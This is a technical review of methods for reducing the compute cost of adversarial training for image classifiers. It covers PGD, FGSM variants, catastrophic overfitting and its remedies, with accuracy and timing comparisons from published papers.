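# Cutting the compute cost of adversarial training: attack schedules, selective attacks and reuse of computation

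## What is adversarial training, and why is it expensive?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks robust to deliberate tampering with their inputs. At each training step, an attack algorithm alters the training examples, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as it can. The network then trains on the altered examples instead of the originals. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The method is about a decade old, and Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count it among the most effective ways to make networks robust.

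Adversarial training is slow because the attack has to run the network forwards and backwards many times before the network learns from each batch of examples. These extra runs account for most of the computation.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted the values in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and its classification changed.

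Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial examples with a linear classifier, which multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. Each change is too small to see, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

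Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples for an image *x* that the classifier correctly assigns to class *c*. An adversarial example for *x* is a valid image *z* that is within distance ε of *x* and for which the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than *c*. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Most work on reducing the compute needed for adversarial training uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

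### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's predictions get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

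Here θ is the network's weights, *x* is an input with correct label *y*, *L* is the loss, and 𝒮 is the set of perturbations δ that the budget allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the inner maximum is small enough for an input, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. Nobody can compute the exact maximum in reasonable time for a deep network of useful size, so every practical version of adversarial training uses an approximate attack.

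The cheapest one is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and his co-authors. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input (how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel) and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This perturbation is exactly the worst one for a linear model such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it is an estimate based on the slope at a single point. FGSM saved computation, since earlier attempts at adversarial training had used a slow constrained optimiser to find each perturbation. With FGSM, Goodfellow and colleagues could train on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, and on MNIST the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

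Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and looks at the slope afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π stands for projection, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping the change to each pixel so that it stays within the budget. PGD-K is the attack with K of these steps. To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, starting from a random point inside the budget. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, give K = 10 as the common setting.

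The extra steps in PGD training can make a model robust to attacks that defeat an FGSM-trained one. Mądry and his co-authors trained the same wide network both ways. The FGSM-trained version classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. This is the end state of what later researchers call catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. The PGD-trained version reached 56.1% against FGSM and 50.0% against a seven-step PGD test. To check whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss, they also restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with similar losses. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search won't find much worse perturbations, though, as they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out a rare one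 that such a search misses.

With K = 10 and a batch of 128 images, one step of full PGD training goes like this:

1. Draw the batch and add random noise, within the budget, to every image.
2. Run the images forwards through the network to get the loss, then run backwards to get the gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by α along the sign of its gradient, and clip the result to the budget and to the valid range of pixel values.
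4. Repeat the second and third stages until the attack has taken ten steps. The weights stay fixed throughout.
5. Run the finished adversarial images forwards and backwards once more, this time to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

For each batch, the algorithm makes eleven passes through the network, ten of them to build perturbations that it uses once and discards. It then builds new perturbations from scratch for the next batch.

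### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation can update the weights

Stage five treats the perturbed images as ordinary training data, and it isn't obvious that this is legitimate. The aim is to lower the worst-case loss, but which perturbation is worst depends on the weights. Changing the weights therefore also changes the worst perturbation, and the update doesn't account for this.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which ignoring it is correct. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, the maximum of *L*(θ, *x*+δ, *y*) over all permitted δ. If the loss is differentiable in the weights, with a gradient that varies continuously, and if a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

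$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

To first order, the worst-case loss changes with the weights in the same way as the loss at a fixed δ*. This saves a lot of computation, because the algorithm doesn't have to differentiate back through the ten attack steps to work out how the attack would change with the weights.

Real networks break these conditions. Most use units such as ReLU, whose output has a kink at zero, so the loss is not differentiable everywhere. Mądry and his co-authors argued that the kinks occupy a negligible share of the space, so training will almost never land on one. PGD also finds local maxima rather than the global maximum. They argued that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss on the adversarial example the attack found.

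When several perturbations are equally bad, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample to a corollary by Mądry and his co-authors, which said that such a step lowers the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and two equally bad perturbations give loss gradients of (1, 0) and (−2, 1) with respect to those weights. Stepping against the first gradient, in direction (−1, 0), lowers the first loss at rate 1 but raises the second at rate 2, so even a tiny step raises the worst-case loss. The direction (−1, −3) would lower both. Latorre and his co-authors proposed looking for such a direction by combining gradients from several adversarial examples of the same input, which is sound but requires more computation. They also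 reported that ordinary PGD training still does better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations across the batch), and that current theory cannot explain why.

Theory gives little guidance on how weak an attack can get before training fails. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a non-optimal solution to the inner problem yields a zero gradient, so training cannot proceed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, but reports that training works anyway, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ten attack steps can be cut to three, or whether half the batch can go without an attack.

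### How researchers score the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack perturbs them within a specified budget. Raising one tends to lower the other. In Mądry et al.'s CIFAR-10 experiments, the wide network had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 3.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD test. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its robust accuracy was 45.8%.

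A model can be tested with a different attack from the one used in training, and the choice affects its measured robustness. PGD testing means running PGD against the finished model, usually with more steps than in training. It can badly overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein traced this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so the attack can't tell which way to change the input. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD effective again on one published defence.

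Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. When they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy fell by over 10 percentage points for 13 of them. PGD testing alone is therefore not enough to show that a training shortcut is harmless.

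Some methods change the training loss itself. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from an identity: robust error equals the error on clean inputs plus the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They built a toy problem in which the best possible classifier for clean inputs has 0% clean error and 100% robust error, while a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both. TRADES puts a dial on this trade-off. Its loss for one example is

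$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

where *f* is the network's output and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities lie, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image and the second rewards giving the same prediction on the perturbed one. A larger β buys robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. The attack inside TRADES maximises *D*, not the classification loss, but it proceeds by the same projected gradient steps.

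Another hazard is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data slowly falls late in adversarial training while the training loss keeps improving. The decline may not show up in clean accuracy. Goodfellow and his co-authors had noticed something related on MNIST, where error had levelled off on clean validation data but not on adversarial validation data, and they used the adversarial validation error to decide when to stop training.

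### Counting the cost in passes

A pass is one forward and backward run of a batch through the network. Ordinary training takes one pass per weight update. Full PGD training takes K passes for the attack and one for the update, or K + 1 in total. TRADES takes roughly K + 2 because its update needs both the clean and the perturbed images. Zhan and colleagues count TRADES the same way.

Cheaper methods often attack only some of the examples, or give different examples different numbers of steps. Let ρ be the fraction of the batch that the method attacks, K the average number of steps those examples receive, and *s* the cost in passes of deciding which ones they are. Then one training step costs about

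$$1 + \rho K + s$$

With K = 10 and every example under attack, ρ is 1, no selection is needed, and the step takes 11 passes. With a quarter of the examples under attack, it takes 3.5 passes plus *s*, the compute used to choose them. If choosing takes a full extra pass, the total is 4.5 and the saving drops from a factor of about 3.1 to about 2.4. If choosing takes only a forward run, *s* is closer to a third of a pass, on the usual rule of thumb that a backward run takes twice as much compute as a forward one.

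This formula is approximate. Attack passes may take slightly less computation than it predicts, because a pass that computes only pixel gradients can skip some of the work needed for a weight update. The formula also measures arithmetic rather than running time, and a smaller attack may finish no sooner on a GPU with spare capacity.

The most widely repeated timing of adversarial training comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, a paper on a faster training method called YOPO. They trained a Wide ResNet-34-10, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards. Ordinary training took 233 minutes, and training with PGD-10 took 2,713 minutes, which is 11.6 times as long. They also timed PGD training with three and five steps. To compare these times with the prediction of K + 1 passes, the last column below multiplies the ordinary training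 time by K + 1.

| Attack steps in training (K) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20 test, ε = 8/255) | Measured minutes | 233 × (K + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.03% | 0.00% | 233 | 233 |
| 3 | 90.07% | 39.18% | 1,134 | 932 |
| 5 | 89.65% | 43.85% | 1,574 | 1,398 |
| 10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 | 2,563 |

Each additional attack step added between 220 and 228 minutes, nearly as long as the whole ordinary run. The formula predicts this if a step takes one pass and the runs have the same number of epochs (an epoch is one trip through the training set). All three adversarial runs also took 150 to 200 minutes more than predicted. They lasted 105 epochs, but the paper doesn't report the number for the ordinary run, so some of the excess could come from a difference in length. The times reflect 2019 hardware, so the ratio of adversarial to ordinary training time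 is more useful than the hours. That ratio depends on K. The 40-step attack that Mądry and his co-authors used for MNIST implies 41 passes per update.

Each pass can also take more compute, because adversarial training can require a larger network. Mądry and his co-authors found that networks need more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images, and that a small network trained against PGD may learn nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary-width network reached 79.4% clean accuracy after PGD training, compared with 87.3% for a version with layers ten times as wide. A larger network needs more compute for each of the K + 1 passes in every update.

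### Where the savings can come from

The total number of network passes in a training run is the number of passes per step, times the number of batches per epoch, times the number of epochs, and a method can save compute by reducing any of the three. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Data Pruning*, factor the running time in much the same way, into network passes, data points and epochs.

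The most direct approach is to lower K, either for the whole run or only early in training, when a partly trained network may not need a strong attack. In the table, going from ten steps to three cut the time by 58%, but it also lowered robust accuracy by almost 8 points while raising clean accuracy by nearly 3. Simply lowering K is therefore not good enough, and a method meant to save computation should offer a better trade-off.

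Lowering ρ leaves part of each batch without an attack. It can be combined with a lower K, but with diminishing returns, because the formula multiplies the two. At ρ = 1, halving K from 10 to 5 saves 5 of 11 passes, while at ρ = 0.25 it saves 1.25 of 3.5. Each step still needs at least one pass, so at K = 10, removing the attack entirely would reduce compute by a factor of eleven, the most that reducing ρ and K can achieve.

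Training on fewer examples or for fewer epochs has no such floor, because it reduces total compute proportionally, including the update passes. The risk is instead that the network will not see enough data to become robust.

The remaining possibility is to reuse computation. A backward pass that computes pixel gradients already goes through every layer and can also compute weight gradients, so an attack step could double as a training step. The algorithm could also keep a perturbation it would normally discard and use it as the starting point for the same image in the next epoch. A good starting point may reduce the number of attack steps needed. Both ideas have the drawback that the weights change before the perturbation is reused, so it was built to fool a slightly different network.

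## Can one attack step do the work of ten?

Replacing a ten-step attack with a single step reduces each weight update from 11 passes to 2. The FGSM-trained network in Mądry et al.'s experiments had no robustness to PGD, so for years this saving did not seem worthwhile. In 2020, researchers found that small changes to the one-step attack recover most of the robustness of full PGD training on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A network trained this way can still lose all of that robustness within an epoch, and researchers disagree about why.

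### How one-step training came back

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, drew on "free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Free training also moves its perturbations in single FGSM-sized steps, yet its models resisted PGD. One difference is that free training starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbation, whereas FGSM starts from the unperturbed image. Because a perturbation made for one batch has no particular relevance to the next, they suspected that any non-zero starting point would work.

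Their attack picks a random point inside the budget, takes one step of size α, and clips the result:

$$\delta_0 \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta_0,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *d* is the number of pixel values, and the recommended α is 1.25ε. The random start adds almost no computation, so an update still takes two passes.

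Each model was tested on CIFAR-10 with a 50-step PGD attack restarted from ten random points. FGSM training from a zero start gave 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.37%, a random start gave 44.01%, and a random start with a larger step of 10/255 gave 46.06%. A step of 16/255 gave 0.00% again. In a sweep of step sizes, every value above 11/255 failed in the same way, so the best setting was very close to those that left the model with no robustness.

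Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random start earlier. Their version randomly moved every pixel up or down by half the budget, then took an FGSM step of the same size. When Wong and colleagues reran it on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6% with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the result depended heavily on the seed. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

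PGD can miss a model's weaknesses, so surviving it does not prove that a model is robust. Wong and colleagues also checked their MNIST models with an exact solver, which can prove that no perturbation within a budget changes a small network's answer. At a budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Such proofs take too long for larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 results rely on attacks alone.

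### What the attack saved and what the recipe saved

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes, while the original PGD code took more than 80 hours on their hardware, but most of that difference came from factors other than the attack.

They borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum in the first half of training and falls back to zero in the second, which lets networks converge in tens of epochs rather than hundreds. Mixed-precision arithmetic does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers, which newer GPUs process faster. They also applied this recipe to PGD and free training, so the time saved by the recipe can be separated from the time saved by the single-step attack.

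| Training method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Minutes to reach about 45% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original recipe | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7, fast recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, fast recipe | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with random start, fast recipe | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

For PGD-7, the new recipe cut the training time by a factor of about 284. It needed about 20 times fewer epochs, and each epoch was about 14 times as fast, partly because the new runs used a smaller network. Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM cut the time by a further factor of 2.8. Each FGSM epoch was 4.1 times as fast, close to the factor of 4 expected from using two passes instead of eight, but FGSM needed 15 epochs to reach a level that PGD reached in 10.

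PGD also keeps an advantage in longer runs. With the fast recipe, 40 epochs of PGD-7 training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% robust accuracy, while 30 epochs of FGSM training took 12 minutes and reached 46.06%, more than 4 points lower. Clean accuracy was 82.46% for PGD and 83.81% for FGSM. Wong and his co-authors described FGSM training as as effective as PGD training, and its robust accuracy does match the 45.8% that Mądry and his co-authors had published.

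On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the comparison is only with free training. At a budget of 2/255, FGSM took 12.1 hours on four GPUs and free training 52.2 hours. Robust accuracy was almost the same, at 43.4% and 43.3%, but clean accuracy was 60.9% for FGSM and 64.4% for free training. At 4/255, the gap in clean accuracy grew to 5 points.

The time ratio again reflects more than the choice of attack, because the FGSM run also used mixed precision, a faster learning-rate schedule and smaller images early in training. Mixed precision alone shortened the FGSM run from 14.6 to 12.1 hours, and would have shortened the free run to 38.8 hours. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the whole fast recipe and the same compute as FGSM, its robust accuracy at 4/255 dropped from 31% to between 27% and 28%. They hadn't tuned the recipe for free training, so this result may understate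 how well free training can do with it.

### What happens when training collapses

Wong and his co-authors named the failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks it in a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step was finding perturbations almost as damaging as those from many steps. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, close to its accuracy on unperturbed images.

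The cause they proposed is curvature in the loss surface, since FGSM relies on the slope staying the same across the whole budget. They tested this assumption with a quantity called gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)^d$$

This measure compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, the value fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

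A simple example shows why this defeats a one-step attack. Let *t* be the fraction of the budget used in the attack's direction, and suppose the loss is 4*t*(1 − *t*), which peaks at *t* = 0.5. The slope at *t* = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves in the right direction, but it goes all the way to *t* = 1, where the loss is zero again. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 and checks the slope each time reaches the peak after two steps.

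This gives training an unintended way to lower its loss. The weight update reduces the loss at the point FGSM reaches. It can do so by making the network robust across the whole perturbation budget, or by bending the loss surface so that FGSM reaches a harmless point, and the training loss falls either way. Once the surface bends, FGSM produces easier examples, so the network is trained less on examples that would fool it, although its clean accuracy can even improve.

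Signs of this process appear before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few FGSM perturbations start to lower the loss instead of raising it while the model still appears to be training normally. Its remedy, a penalty on these abnormal examples, adds very little computation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise, and its weights grew while the other filters' weights did not. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. They couldn't identify equivalent filters in deep networks, so the small network shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it is the usual one.

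They also explain why training works at first. Randomly initialised networks are fairly close to linear within the perturbation budget, and their ResNet-18 began with a gradient alignment of 0.85. The network becomes less linear later, as the weights move away from their random initial values.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so a network could also learn to infer the label from the perturbation. He, Li and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) by giving each image a random label, generating an FGSM perturbation for that label, and checking whether the network predicted it. They concluded that the label information in the perturbation eventually dominates the network's predictions, and that this could be a primary cause of the collapse. This explanation is compatible with the curvature account, because a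 network that recognises the perturbation and answers correctly has a low loss at exactly the point FGSM reaches.

### Why a random start helps, and where it stops helping

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the perturbations more varied. FGSM from a zero start changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so the network is never trained on intermediate perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by modifying PGD-10 training to use only maximum-size perturbations. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so intermediate perturbations don't seem to be necessary.

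They argued instead that the random start makes perturbations smaller on average. A random start followed by a step and clipping often leaves pixels short of the limit. With the recommended step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255. The linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. If smaller perturbations are the whole benefit, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do equally well. It reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full-size FGSM. All three runs used early stopping.

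Without early stopping, the random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. The random start may have done harm on ImageNet, where plain FGSM training at 6/255 kept 20.6% robust accuracy while the version with a random start fell to 0.1%. Each version was run only once.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. After each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch and stopped training when accuracy against it suddenly dropped. A run with a zero start that was stopped this way kept 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%, compared with 85.2% for the completed run. The other remedies try to prevent the collapse so that training can finish.

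Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big]$$

They used λ = 0.2 at a budget of 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times as slow as FGSM, equivalent to about six passes per update. Their results on CIFAR-10, again under a 50-step PGD test with ten restarts and without early stopping, were as follows.

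| Training method | Passes per update | Clean, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Clean, ε = 16/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 2 | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 6 | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

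At 8/255, two-step PGD is a better choice than GradAlign. It had slightly higher clean and robust accuracy with about half the compute, and its robust accuracy was within 2 points of PGD-10's. Earlier papers reported much worse results for attacks with two or three steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attributed the difference mainly to the learning-rate schedule and the step size. They set the step size to half the perturbation budget and used no random start. Adding a random start without changing the step size lowered robust accuracy from 48.4% to 45.1%.

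At 16/255, a second step does not reliably prevent training from collapsing. PGD-2 averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, because some runs collapsed and others did not. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.8% and cut the standard deviation to 0.4. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore also occur with two-step attacks, although *SORA* (2026) notes that it is more common with one-step attacks.

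A cheaper remedy is to add more noise. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues introduced N-FGSM, which treats the noise as data augmentation, separate from the attack:

$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \quad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)^d, \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)\big)$$

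N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbation back to the budget ε, so a pixel can end up as far as 3ε from its original value. Clipping would cancel much of the attack. Suppose the noise raises a pixel by 1.5ε and the attack raises it by another ε. Clipping then puts the pixel at +ε, the same place it would be without the attack. In the N-FGSM paper's experiments, clipping clearly lowered robust accuracy, and the drop grew with the strength of the noise.

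N-FGSM needs only two passes per update. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared it with other methods under the same training protocol. N-FGSM reached 47.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after 1,941 seconds of training, GradAlign reached 48.0% after 5,612 seconds, and full PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% after 7,027 seconds.

N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are larger than those from FGSM with a random start. This undermines part of the earlier explanation, because smaller perturbations can't be the only way to keep one-step training stable. The broader curvature account still fits, since de Jorge and colleagues also found that the loss surface stays smooth after N-FGSM training, much as it does with GradAlign. The noise seems to limit sharp bends in the surface without an explicit penalty.

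Label information elimination, which Pan, Tang and colleagues presented in 2025, removes label information from the perturbations during training. Pan and Yao measured 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, which is within half a point of full PGD training in 37% of the time. Both helped develop the method, so an independent measurement would be stronger evidence. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) also relaxes the labels, after finding that perturbations made from images the network already misclassifies are closely linked to the collapse.

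Other remedies adjust the step size for each example or start the attack from stored perturbations. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead uses PGD for part of the training run.

### Is the collapse a drift in the weights?

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) studied the weights instead of the loss surface around each image. Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and a running average of past weights every 100 batches. In the 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept robust accuracy at 44% to 46% throughout.

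Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point:

$$w(a) = \bar{w} + a\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

Here *w̄* is the average and *w* the current weights. He did this for 12 pairs of checkpoints from before and after the collapse. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, but on the paths after the collapse the model lost 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not push them back.

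Much of this fits the curvature account. During the collapse, the cosine between the directions of the one-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, a divergence Andriushchenko and Flammarion had also seen. Pan measured more often and found a warning period of 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, during which the cosine fell gradually from 0.79 to 0.32. Images with a small margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class) tended to lose their robustness first.

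The two accounts differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If a bent surface makes FGSM harmless, the loss under FGSM should fall. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% suggests that it does, but Pan found that the collapsed weights had no better training loss than the average.

Label smoothing might explain part of this discrepancy. Pan's protocol lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 64%, under the usual definition of label smoothing, and divides the rest among the other nine classes. No network can then get its loss below about 1.44, while one that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the range between those two values, so the path is less flat than it seems from the percentage.

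The timing also counts against aimless drift. Pan's three runs all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which would be surprising if nothing pushed the weights in a consistent direction. He acknowledges that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually moves the average too. His argument that averaging cancels the drift assumes no such bias, so it doesn't fully apply to the runs in which he measured the collapse.

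His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops more than 8 points below its best. He combined this with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together. None of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with the reset, compared with two of four without it. AutoAttack accuracy with the reset averaged 50.45%, and a run took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD training.

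Four successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The result also depends on the threshold for triggering a reset. On one seed, waiting for a 10-point drop delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final AutoAttack accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. For plain FGSM training, accuracy with the reset was only 38.34%, about the same as the averaged weights achieve without a reset.

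### Or does the network learn a trigger?

A backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker plants during training so that a particular pattern, called a trigger, determines the network's answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) that one-step training can accidentally create a weak backdoor. On their view, FGSM perturbations for images of the same class share a faint pattern, and the network learns to recognise that pattern instead of learning to resist the attack.

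To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushed new perturbations away from their class average. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, FGSM with a random start ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD-10 without the extra term and 33.99% with it. This supports the idea that patterns shared within a class contribute to the failure, but the term also changes the training objective and could stabilise training for some other reason.

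Some of their other measurements fit poorly with the trigger account. FGSM perturbations within a class were less alike than PGD perturbations, although a strong common pattern should make them resemble one another. The overall distributions of perturbations for different classes also overlapped completely after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues argue that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation, and point out that the network's predictions on FGSM examples within a class were unusually uniform.

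They also borrowed a treatment for backdoors, fine-tuning the collapsed model on clean images for one epoch. This restored robustness, but the collapse tended to come back when FGSM training resumed. A more lasting remedy came from the weights themselves. Collapsed models had some weights far from the typical size in their layer, so Zhao and his co-authors added a penalty on these outliers:

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{w \in W_l} \exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar{w}_l|}{\bar{w}_l + 10^{-5}} - 10\right)|w - \bar{w}_l|$$

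In this formula, *W_l* is the set of weights in convolutional layer *l*, and *w̄_l* is their average absolute size. The exponential keeps the penalty tiny for ordinary weights but makes it grow steeply for extreme ones. The penalty needs no extra attack passes, and in a separate experiment with ordinary training it lengthened the run only from 15.4 to 15.5 minutes. With the penalty, FGSM with a random start avoided collapse in all three runs at 16/255 and finished with 74.8% clean accuracy and 15.7% under AutoAttack.

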